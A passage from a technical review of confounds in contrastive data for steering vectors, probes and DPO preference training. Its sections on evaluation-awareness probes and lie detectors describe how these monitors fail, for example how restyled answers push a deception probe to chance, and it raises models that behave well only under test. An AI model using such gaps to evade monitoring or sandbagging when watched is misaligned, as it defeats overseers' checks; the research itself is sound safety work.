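where $o_0$ are the logits without steering and $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes when each activation changes slightly. Suppose there is a direction $v_0$ that has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

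$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Since $v_0$ can have any size, there are infinitely many such vectors. In a toy model with three activations, of which only the first two affect the output, $(2,3,0)$ and $(2,3,7)$ steer identically, although the cosine between them is only 0.46. Testing more outputs can't reveal which of them is "the" direction for a trait.

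The algebra is sound, but it holds only for the linear approximation, which is good for small steering strengths. It also requires directions that have no effect on the output. A model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand activations per layer, so every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer from how little the activations vary across 200 prompts that many directions have no effect, but they acknowledge that they haven't verified that these are the directions the Jacobian maps to zero.

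In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, they added random directions perpendicular to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to compare the outputs. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. But in a separate test across different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

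The logits suggest that the added directions did affect the model. For formality in Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction as long as the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 40.9, almost as far as the steering vector itself had moved them (43.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further. In Qwen, adding a direction moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the vector did. But a ratio of about 0.71 is expected if the model responded equally to every direction, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as either is long. The experiment does show that quite different outputs can get the same formality score.

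They also compared two ways of computing a vector from the same pairs: the mean difference and the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, yet the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much, and the reported comparison can't rule this out because it has no unsteered score.

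The theorem has little bearing on confounds in steered answers, because a direction that doesn't affect the output can't make them longer or more formal. A length component does affect the output, and counting the tokens in steered answers can reveal it. With the email pair, someone who tests only formality would miss it. Components that don't affect the output matter more when somebody uses a vector to monitor a model, as Anthropic does with persona vectors, because two vectors that steer identically can give different readings of the same activations.

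### The parts of an "unsafe" vector

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, offer a way to find out what a vector contains. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,192 prompts with highly unsafe responses and 8,192 with safe ones, and recorded the activations at every response token. The ordinary "unsafe" vector is the average over all unsafe tokens minus the average over all safe ones. Every token counts equally, so long responses influence the vector more than short ones.

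To split the vector up, they matched each unsafe token with the safe token in the same batch whose activations were most similar, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This should cancel much of what belongs to the token itself and leave the difference in context. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned 16 directions and rebuilt each difference by adding about four of them, without subtracting any. Finally, they steered the model with each direction and had another AI model describe how the answers changed.

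Many of the parts were topics, such as hacking, explosives and disinformation. Others resembled refusal, and these appeared in both layers of both models. Some of these made the model call the request illegal or unethical, and others made it give a vague overview without the requested details. Removing a refusal-like part from the vector changed the steered model's behaviour, mainly in the earlier layers.

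The safe and unsafe responses didn't have to answer the same prompts, which may explain why the "unsafe" vector unexpectedly contains refusal. Unsafe responses mostly come with dangerous requests, and a dangerous request is likely to activate a chatbot's internal representation of refusal even when the response complies. The contrast then includes the danger of the request as well as the harmfulness of the answer. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same dangerous requests would be better, although safe answers are often refusals, which would introduce refusal on the safe side of the contrast.

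A vector's name can also be broader than its contents. In the earlier Qwen layer, the "unsafe" vector was mainly about cyberattacks. In another test, Hiramatsu and colleagues contrasted medical research questions with general instructions. Some parts of the resulting vector were about diseases and cell biology, but others reflected the register of medical papers, with frequent references to studies and, in one case, frequent use of the word "patients".

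Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each vector's effects were by comparing descriptions of its effect on 128 instructions. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.14 to 0.21 for the medical vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the parts. Some of the improvement came from filtering, because AI judges had already removed parts that were vague, irrelevant or redundant. The things they want to filter out include subtle shifts in style and tone. This makes sense for finding clean topics, but a developer checking a pair set for confounds would need to keep the parts that capture those shifts.

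### Which pairs predict reliable steering

The studies so far examine finished vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether the pairs could predict how well a vector would work. Braun used 36 of the multiple-choice data sets that Tan and colleagues used, the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions.

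One predictor is agreement among the pairs. Each pair gives its own difference in activations, and Braun measured the cosine between that difference and the final vector. Where the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer answers the wrong way. The other predictor is how well the two sides separate along the vector. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two sides along it, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations, the separation is

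$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}$$

Data sets with a high $d'$ were also easier to steer. In the six most steerable data sets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. In the six least steerable ones, about half did.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to conflict with this. Across 50 behaviours, the size of the activation difference between positive and negative examples had no meaningful relationship with how strongly steered outputs showed the trait. The measures differ because $d'$ divides the difference by the spread, and a large difference can come with a large overlap. But Braun also found that more steerable data sets tended to have larger raw differences, so the definitions can't explain all of the disagreement.

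Neither of Braun's predictors can detect a steady confound, and a confound can even improve their scores. In the invented invoice set, admitting a mistake adds 2 units along an honesty direction. If each pair also has 4 units of random variation in other directions, the typical cosine between a pair's difference and the vector is $2/\sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 0.45$. If the honest replies are also 60 tokens longer, which adds 3 units along a length direction, the cosine rises to $\sqrt{13}/\sqrt{13+16} \approx 0.67$. The pairs agree more because they now share two differences. High agreement suggests that a vector will have a consistent effect, but a developer still has to find out what that effect is.

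For each data set, Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Instructions and examples made the pairs agree much more. When the prompts included an instruction but no answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs on most data sets. Yet these vectors steered no better on average than the others. A repeated instruction adds the same difference to every pair, so its wording may explain part of the extra agreement.

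The seven vectors for a behaviour were sometimes very different, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar. With every type of prompt, 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, in which case better prompts wouldn't help much. That may be right for these data sets, but the test measured only the choice between two answer tokens. Two vectors could change that choice equally but affect the length or tone of a written reply differently.

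A direct test would build two vectors for the same trait, one from pairs matched for length, register and tone and one from unmatched pairs, and compare their effects on free text. A limited search found no such experiment. The closest work is Braun's seven prompt types and a test by Xenos and colleagues in which a deliberately skewed mix of topics nearly halved the steering score. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) states the usual expectation, that comparing matched alternatives for the same input reduces confounding from content.

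The test would have to change the texts, not just how they are paired. As Braun points out, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the two sides' means, so re-pairing the same texts leaves the vector unchanged. A matched version of the invoice set would need new replies, with brief and detailed versions of both the admissions and the excuses, each written formally and casually. If the original set's vector made answers longer and more formal while the matched set's vector only made them more honest, the difference would be due to the confounds.

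## Probes for test awareness and lying

When a steering vector contains a confound such as length, the extra length shows up in the model's answers. The same confound is easier to miss in a probe, which produces only a score. Developers want to use probes as monitors, for example to detect whether a model is lying or has recognised a test, since a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them.

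### One direction for steering and probing

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use the same direction for both purposes. In each of their 16 pairs, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. From these pairs they compute a steering vector in the usual way and scale it to length 1, which gives $\hat v$. To use $\hat v$ as a probe, they compute

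$$s(x) = h(x)^\top \hat v$$

where $h(x)$ are the activations at the last token of prompt $x$. If the pairs also differed in length, $\hat v$ would have a length component, and the length of a new prompt would affect its score.

Most of the probes below come from logistic regression, which can weight a confound more heavily than a steering vector does. If the activations follow a bell curve around each side's average, with the same spread on both sides, and the features vary independently, the best weight for each feature is proportional to the gap between the two sides' averages divided by the feature's variance. In the invented invoice set, the honest replies were 2 units further along the honesty direction and 3 units further along the length direction. Suppose that within each side, honesty has a standard deviation of 2 and length a standard deviation of 1. The weights are then proportional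 to $2/4 = 0.5$ and $3/1 = 3$, so the probe gives length six times the weight of honesty, while the steering vector contained only 1.5 times as much length as honesty. A small difference can therefore dominate a probe if it is very consistent, as with a fixed template.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards has 0.

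Heidari and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tested, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. But the test compared real conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark, and these differ in style and layout as well as purpose. Even with closely matched training pairs, a result like this can't show which of those differences the score reflects.

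### Real requests that look like tests

Earlier studies of test awareness often trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a two-by-two design to separate a prompt's purpose from its format.

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
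| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

The rewritten requests are the key part of the design. DeepSeek-V3 sorted user requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote only those that suited a benchmark format. When writing multiple-choice questions, it had to give exactly four options, keep the original task, and avoid hinting at the right answer or mentioning a test.

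Length was an obvious confound, because the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests only 113. Devbunova corrected this with histogram matching, which divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many user requests from each range as there were benchmark questions in it. This produced 1,076 prompts of each kind, with nearly the same distribution of lengths. But the selected requests are longer than typical ones, so they may also be unusual in other ways.

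Devbunova trained an ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and casual user requests, and another probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
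| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe sorted the prompts almost perfectly by format, so it was highly accurate on the two groups that resembled its training data and misclassified nearly every prompt in the other two. These results are for layer 24, but the error rate on rewritten requests was above 94% at every layer reported.

One objection is that a request rewritten with four answer options looks like an exam question. Devbunova labels it as real use because of where it came from, but the model receives only the text, and a person might call it a test too. The ordinary probe's failure on casual test prompts does little to answer this objection, because those prompts are hard to recognise as tests. The experiment still shows that format alone can trigger the probe, so a high score isn't evidence that the model has inferred a prompt's purpose.

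Register had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual requests in an academic tone without changing their layout, the ordinary probe classified about 0% of them as tests. This doesn't show that register is harmless in general, because layout separated the training groups so well that other features could add little to the probe's accuracy in training. A difference in register might have mattered more if the groups had had the same layout.

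### Leaked answers that hid the effect

An audit showed that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes included part of an answer in its rewrites, such as a filled-in "Answer:" field or the outline of a solution. Removing these leaks raised the error rate. The ordinary probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the cleanup and 94–95% afterwards. For rewrites that also had an academic tone, the share rose from 51–68% to 88–91%.

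A likely reason is that benchmark questions normally stop before the answer. The probe used the activations at the last token, and a leaked answer made the end of the prompt look different, which partly cancelled the effect of the format. Without the audit, Devbunova would have reported a much weaker effect.

### Did the second probe learn to recognise tests?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes Devbunova's second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources.

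The casual test prompts make this especially plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, so little identified it as part of a test. The probe still classified 100% of these lines as tests. Length could have helped, since histogram matching covered only the two groups used to train the ordinary probe. The MuTual lines were shorter than the casual requests, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer than the benchmark questions. The texts labelled as real use therefore tended to be longer in both formats, so length was still a confound even though crossing format with purpose had removed the format confound.

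Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as real use. If the second probe had learned a general concept of being tested, it should have classified at least some of them as tests, unless the model doesn't represent them that way. Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one 8-billion-parameter model, uses only linear probes and relies partly on stand-ins for real test and user prompts. The model may still represent test contexts in a way these probes can't isolate.

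### Larger models rely more on context

Model size may matter too. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six fairly small models judge whether a text came from a test or from real use and explain their reasoning. A larger model sorted the explanations into categories. In the table, "surface cues" means rigid formatting and artificial details such as placeholder names.

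| Model | Surface cues | Reasoning about the purpose | Recalling a known benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

The larger models reasoned more about the purpose of the text, but most of their explanations still relied on surface cues. Recalling a benchmark shouldn't count as understanding context either, since a model can recognise a familiar question without thinking about why someone is asking it.

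A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the model's choice. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few markers and more on the text as a whole, although a model responding to formal register would also draw on many tokens.

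If the trend continues, larger models may contain more information about context that a probe could detect. But a probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chat could still rely on format alone, because format would be enough to separate them.

### Telling a model to lie

Lies are harder to collect than test questions because researchers have to establish that the model knew the truth. The usual shortcut is to instruct it to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use pairs in which the same statement, such as a fact about blue whales, follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other. They insert the statement as the model's reply and ignore its last five tokens, so that the text stops before it becomes clearly true or false. The replies in each pair are identical, so they can't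 differ in length, register or tone.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design with 306 true facts and trains the probe only on tokens from the reply, since words such as "honest" and "deceptive" in the instruction would reveal the label. But the activations at each reply token also depend on the text before it, so they can still reflect any difference between the two instructions, including the idea of playing a character or doing something wrong.

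Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices most affected performance. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But only the instruction differs within a pair, so its wording would matter just as much if the probes had learned some other effect of the instruction.

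### A length confound that explained little

Length is an obvious suspect when a lying prompt includes extra instructions. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for signs of lying in the residual rank, a measure of how varied a model's activations are across a text. The activations in one layer form a table with a row for each token. The table's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how much of its content lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is the share outside the first eight:

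$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

A longer text adds rows, which can raise this share even if nothing else changes. If all the singular values were equal, a text of 43 tokens would score $1 - 8/43 \approx 0.81$ and a text of 73 tokens would score 0.89. Real activations are much less evenly spread, but length could still affect the score, so it needed checking.

Nyoma tested Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on 20 geography facts. Honest prompts asked a plain question, while lying prompts set up a role-play that required a false answer. The average residual rank was 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lying ones. Nyoma then added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until they matched the lying prompts in length. The honest average rose to 0.179, but the lying prompt still scored higher for all 20 facts, and the AUROC stayed at 1. The padding closed about a quarter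 of the gap, so length had some effect but wasn't the main explanation.

The sample is small, so a result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%. All the facts were also about geography. The padding is a weak match for the role-play instructions, because repeating one word adds less variety to the activations than the same number of different words. Neutral text of normal variety would be a stricter test. The two sides also still differed in the role-play itself.

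Nyoma acknowledges that last problem for a separate probe, which separated honest answers from lies perfectly, even on subjects it hadn't been trained on. All the lies came from the same role-play template, so the probe may have learned the template. Nyoma later trained probes on lies from the role-play and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC within the same model family was 0.873, which suggests the template explains only part of the signal.

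Padding can also introduce a confound of its own. One probe trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.96 when Nyoma applied it to another model, Phi-3. After padding, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, meaning the probe almost always scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma couldn't determine whether length explained the original result.

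Another control in *Rift* is less convincing. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another copy to answer wrongly every time. The first copy's residual rank was 0.165 when it lied, while the second copy's was 0.077 for the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with knowledge that only the first copy has. But only the lying prompts contained the trigger. When the first copy answered honestly without the trigger, it scored 0.076, almost the same as the second copy. The trigger, which also lengthened the prompt, could therefore explain the difference.

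### Alarms for sarcasm and rehearsed lines

Other researchers have tested lie detectors on texts that contain falsehoods but no attempt to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. In one test, an actor rehearses a student's excuse that "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Other tests involved sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translating someone else's lie.

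Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the examples involving sarcasm, wrong-answer games, counterfactuals and rehearsed lines. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie, or spoke as an alien visiting Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the rate was 96% for the probe trained on role-play and 4% for the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to features that often accompany deception, such as role-play or false statements. The rate for paraphrases may be lower partly because the score is averaged over the whole reply, and the model sometimes surrounded the paraphrase with harmless explanation.

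Natarajan and colleagues found similar errors. Their standard probe often flagged fiction, and also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation. They tried to reduce such errors with instruction pairs aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or outright lies. A single new pair, chosen in advance on a small validation set, raised the average AUROC across ten data sets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair for each data set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Choosing this way inflates the figure, but the gain wasn't just luck. The probe that did best on half of a data set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

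### Style changes that defeated a deception probe

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested register and tone more directly. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary answers from Gemma 3 models. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including formal academic language, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter one. Formal academic language alone reduced the AUROC for the larger model to 0.482, whereas an academic tone made almost no difference to Devbunova's probe.

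Kumar's explanation is that the honest and deceptive instructions also produced small differences in style, which the probe learned. A new style instruction would override those differences, especially in larger models, which follow such instructions more closely.

To repair the probe, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested it on the other four. For the largest model, the AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983. Most of the improvement from 0.485 came from the second experiment's use of a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921. The new examples account only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. They helped most with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

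Training on varied styles also doesn't correct wrong labels. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the right answer despite its instruction to lie. The original probe detected these almost exactly as well as it detected actual lies. Kumar concludes that the probe responds to the instruction to deceive, and may do so even after training on several styles.

### Training pairs in which the truth disobeys

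von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, redesigned the training pairs to separate truth from obedience. They first collected 8,916 replies from three models. For each question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could do well on these replies just by recognising the character's instructions, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

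They suspected that many probes had learned to recognise obedience rather than truth, because chatbots are usually supposed to tell the truth. To test this, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

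| Training pairs | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
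| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the redesigned probe. In its forced-opposite questions, the model might be told to answer "No" to everything, including whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contains both answers and labels "Yes" as honest even though it disobeys the instruction. The model gives the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability, so the truthful answer is also the less likely one. Like Devbunova's rewritten requests, these examples supply combinations that the usual training data lacks.

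A perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. On the more informative character test, adding forced-opposite questions on the same topics raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975, so the new topic of chemical symbols can't explain the improvement. The full probe also scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. It did worse on some fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3.

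Other confounds probably remain. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes track obedience, the likelihood of an answer or a character's beliefs. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. None of the tests isolated length, register or tone. In one published example, the truthful reply about the Moon landing has 23 words and cites expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's has 17 and is much blunter. The new probe is less likely to have learned such differences, because its training statements are short and differ mainly in a fact, such as whether a city is in Russia or South Africa.

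The two groups also disagree about what a lie detector should detect. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest because nobody is trying to mislead the user. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false claim as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and the user may be misinformed either way. A probe that satisfies one definition will fail some tests based on the other. A developer who wants to detect falsehood can use pairs of true and false statements like those in the redesigned set. Detecting an attempt to deceive requires pairs with the same false statement on both sides, such as an excuse that a student tells a teacher and the same excuse in a rehearsal.

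## Adding pairs of equally good responses

Von Klinski and colleagues improved a lie detector by adding examples in which the truthful answer breaks an instruction, a combination that ordinary data lacks. A similar fix for preference training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in something irrelevant, such as length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training and base it on a theory of how DPO comes to rely on irrelevant features.

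### Two routes to an irrelevant feature

The theory is about log-linear models, which score a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Two features are enough to show the idea: merit, which should decide the preference, and length, which shouldn't. For each pair, let $\Delta_c$ be the merit of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta_s$ be the same difference in length. The chosen response's lead in implicit reward is then

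$$u = w_c\,\Delta_c + w_s\,\Delta_s$$

where the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ include the factor $\beta$ and start at zero. If the leads stay small, the DPO loss has a simple approximation, and with two features the weight on length settles at

$$w_s = \frac{2\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c]\big)}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]^2}$$

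The length weight can differ from zero because of mean bias or correlation leakage. Mean bias, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s] \neq 0$, occurs when chosen responses are longer or shorter than rejected ones on average. Correlation leakage, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s] \neq 0$, occurs when the length difference tends to rise or fall with the merit difference across pairs.

As an example with invented figures, suppose length is measured in hundreds of tokens and the scales are chosen so that $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]$ are both 1. The labels are noisy, so the chosen response is better by only 0.3 on average. If chosen responses are also 20 tokens longer on average and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]$ is zero, the merit weight is 0.6 and the length weight, which comes from mean bias alone, is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

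For leakage alone, suppose the average lengths are equal but $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s] = 0.5$. The chosen response is then longer mostly in pairs where it is clearly better, and shorter in the others. The length weight becomes

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(0 - 0.5 \times 0.3)}{1 - 0.25} = -0.4$$

so the model learns to prefer short responses even though the two sides have the same average length. The negative sign looks odd, but it follows from the shape of the loss. Near the start of training, $-\log\sigma(u)$ is approximately $(u-2)^2/8$ plus a constant, so DPO acts as if it were trying to give every chosen response the same lead of 2. Merit alone would produce very uneven leads. A penalty on length evens them out, because it lowers the lead where merit has already made it large.

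Equal average length therefore closes only the first route. Matching the two sides within every pair closes both, because $\Delta_s$ is then always zero.

### When the two routes cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that either route generally gives the irrelevant feature a nonzero weight, except where the two contributions cancel exactly. One of these exceptions matters in practice, although they set them all aside as vanishingly rare. Suppose that better responses tend to be longer and that annotators judge only merit, with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Chosen responses will then be longer on average, but only because they are better. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would produce an average gap of 15 tokens, but the formula would still give a length weight of exactly zero.

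A developer who saw that 15-token gap might balance the average lengths without changing the correlation. This would lower the length weight from 0 to −0.4, creating a bias against length.

Real preference data is unlikely to match this ideal case. Annotators may favour longer responses regardless of quality, and a model's internal measure of quality is imperfect, so length can carry information about quality that this measure misses. Even in the ideal case, the weight on length rises at first, because the earliest updates depend only on the average differences. If training stops early, the model may keep some of that weight.

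### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

The formula depends on averages over the whole distribution the data is drawn from, not on the number of pairs. As with steering vectors, adding more pairs averages out random gaps but doesn't remove a systematic one.

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall in new conditions into two parts. The estimation error comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The shift error comes from relying on a correlation that no longer holds, and it remains even with unlimited data. In the mean-bias example, the better response's average lead is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.26$ when better responses are 20 tokens longer than worse ones. If better responses later become 20 tokens shorter than worse ones, the lead falls to $0.18 - 0.08 = 0.10$. If the correlation never changes, relying on length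 does little harm.

A small neural network showed the same pattern. When the researchers reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features, the network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The test was extreme because the main shortcut tracked quality with much less noise than the legitimate features did. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, accuracy rose to about 70% in the larger runs.

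### How tie training works

A developer builds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ greatly in the irrelevant feature. In the invoice set, a pair could be two admissions that state the same facts, one long and formal and the other short and casual. A coin toss decides which response counts as chosen, because always choosing the same style would teach a new bias. The pair then joins the ordinary ones under the usual DPO loss. Pairs that match in the irrelevant feature, like Geng and colleagues' control pairs with equal numbers of headings, don't reduce the model's reliance on it.

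Random labels may seem to contain no information, but they penalise any confident preference. If the model gives one response a lead of $m$ over the other, the average loss over both possible labels is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

When a coin flip decides which of two equally good responses is labelled as preferred, the average logistic loss depends on $m$, the model's lead for one response over the other. The loss is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at $m = 2$. Suppose the model favours the longer response by 2 points. If the coin picks the longer response, the update is scaled by only 0.12, because the model already agrees with the label. If the coin picks the shorter one, the update is scaled by 0.88. On average, these updates shrink the lead until it reaches zero, where they balance. Since the responses are equally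 good, only the weight on length can produce a lead, so training reduces that weight.

How far it falls depends on the number of ties and on how much their responses differ. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the mean squared length difference in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity in the ties. Under further assumptions, including one that rules out badly designed ties, the length weight falls to at most this fraction of its former size:

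$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

The next table applies the theory to the three invented cases. Ties make up 30% of the data, and their mean squared length difference is 5, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 220 tokens.

| Average length gap | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]$ | Length weight without ties | Length weight with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
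| 0 tokens | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 15 tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ties weaken both routes without disturbing the model that already ignored length, whereas balancing the average lengths would have disturbed it. In simulations with five relevant and five irrelevant features, Moya and colleagues found that the weights shrank about as much as the formula predicts.

### A test with invented hotels

The language-model test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and 5,000 ordinary pairs of made-up hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The researchers created ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality. They randomly chose one hotel in each tie to have the most attractive values for all seven details and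 gave the other the least attractive values.

The table shows the model's accuracy at picking the better hotel when the irrelevant details kept their link with quality, lost it or reversed it. Ties made up 30% of the data in the last two rows. In the low-contrast ties, the irrelevant details were still linked to quality, so two hotels of similar quality also had similar details.

| Training data | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
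|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The low-contrast ties are a useful control because they added the same number of examples with random labels. They also helped, but the further rise from 76.9% to 86.7% must come from the greater contrast. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on reversed details by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

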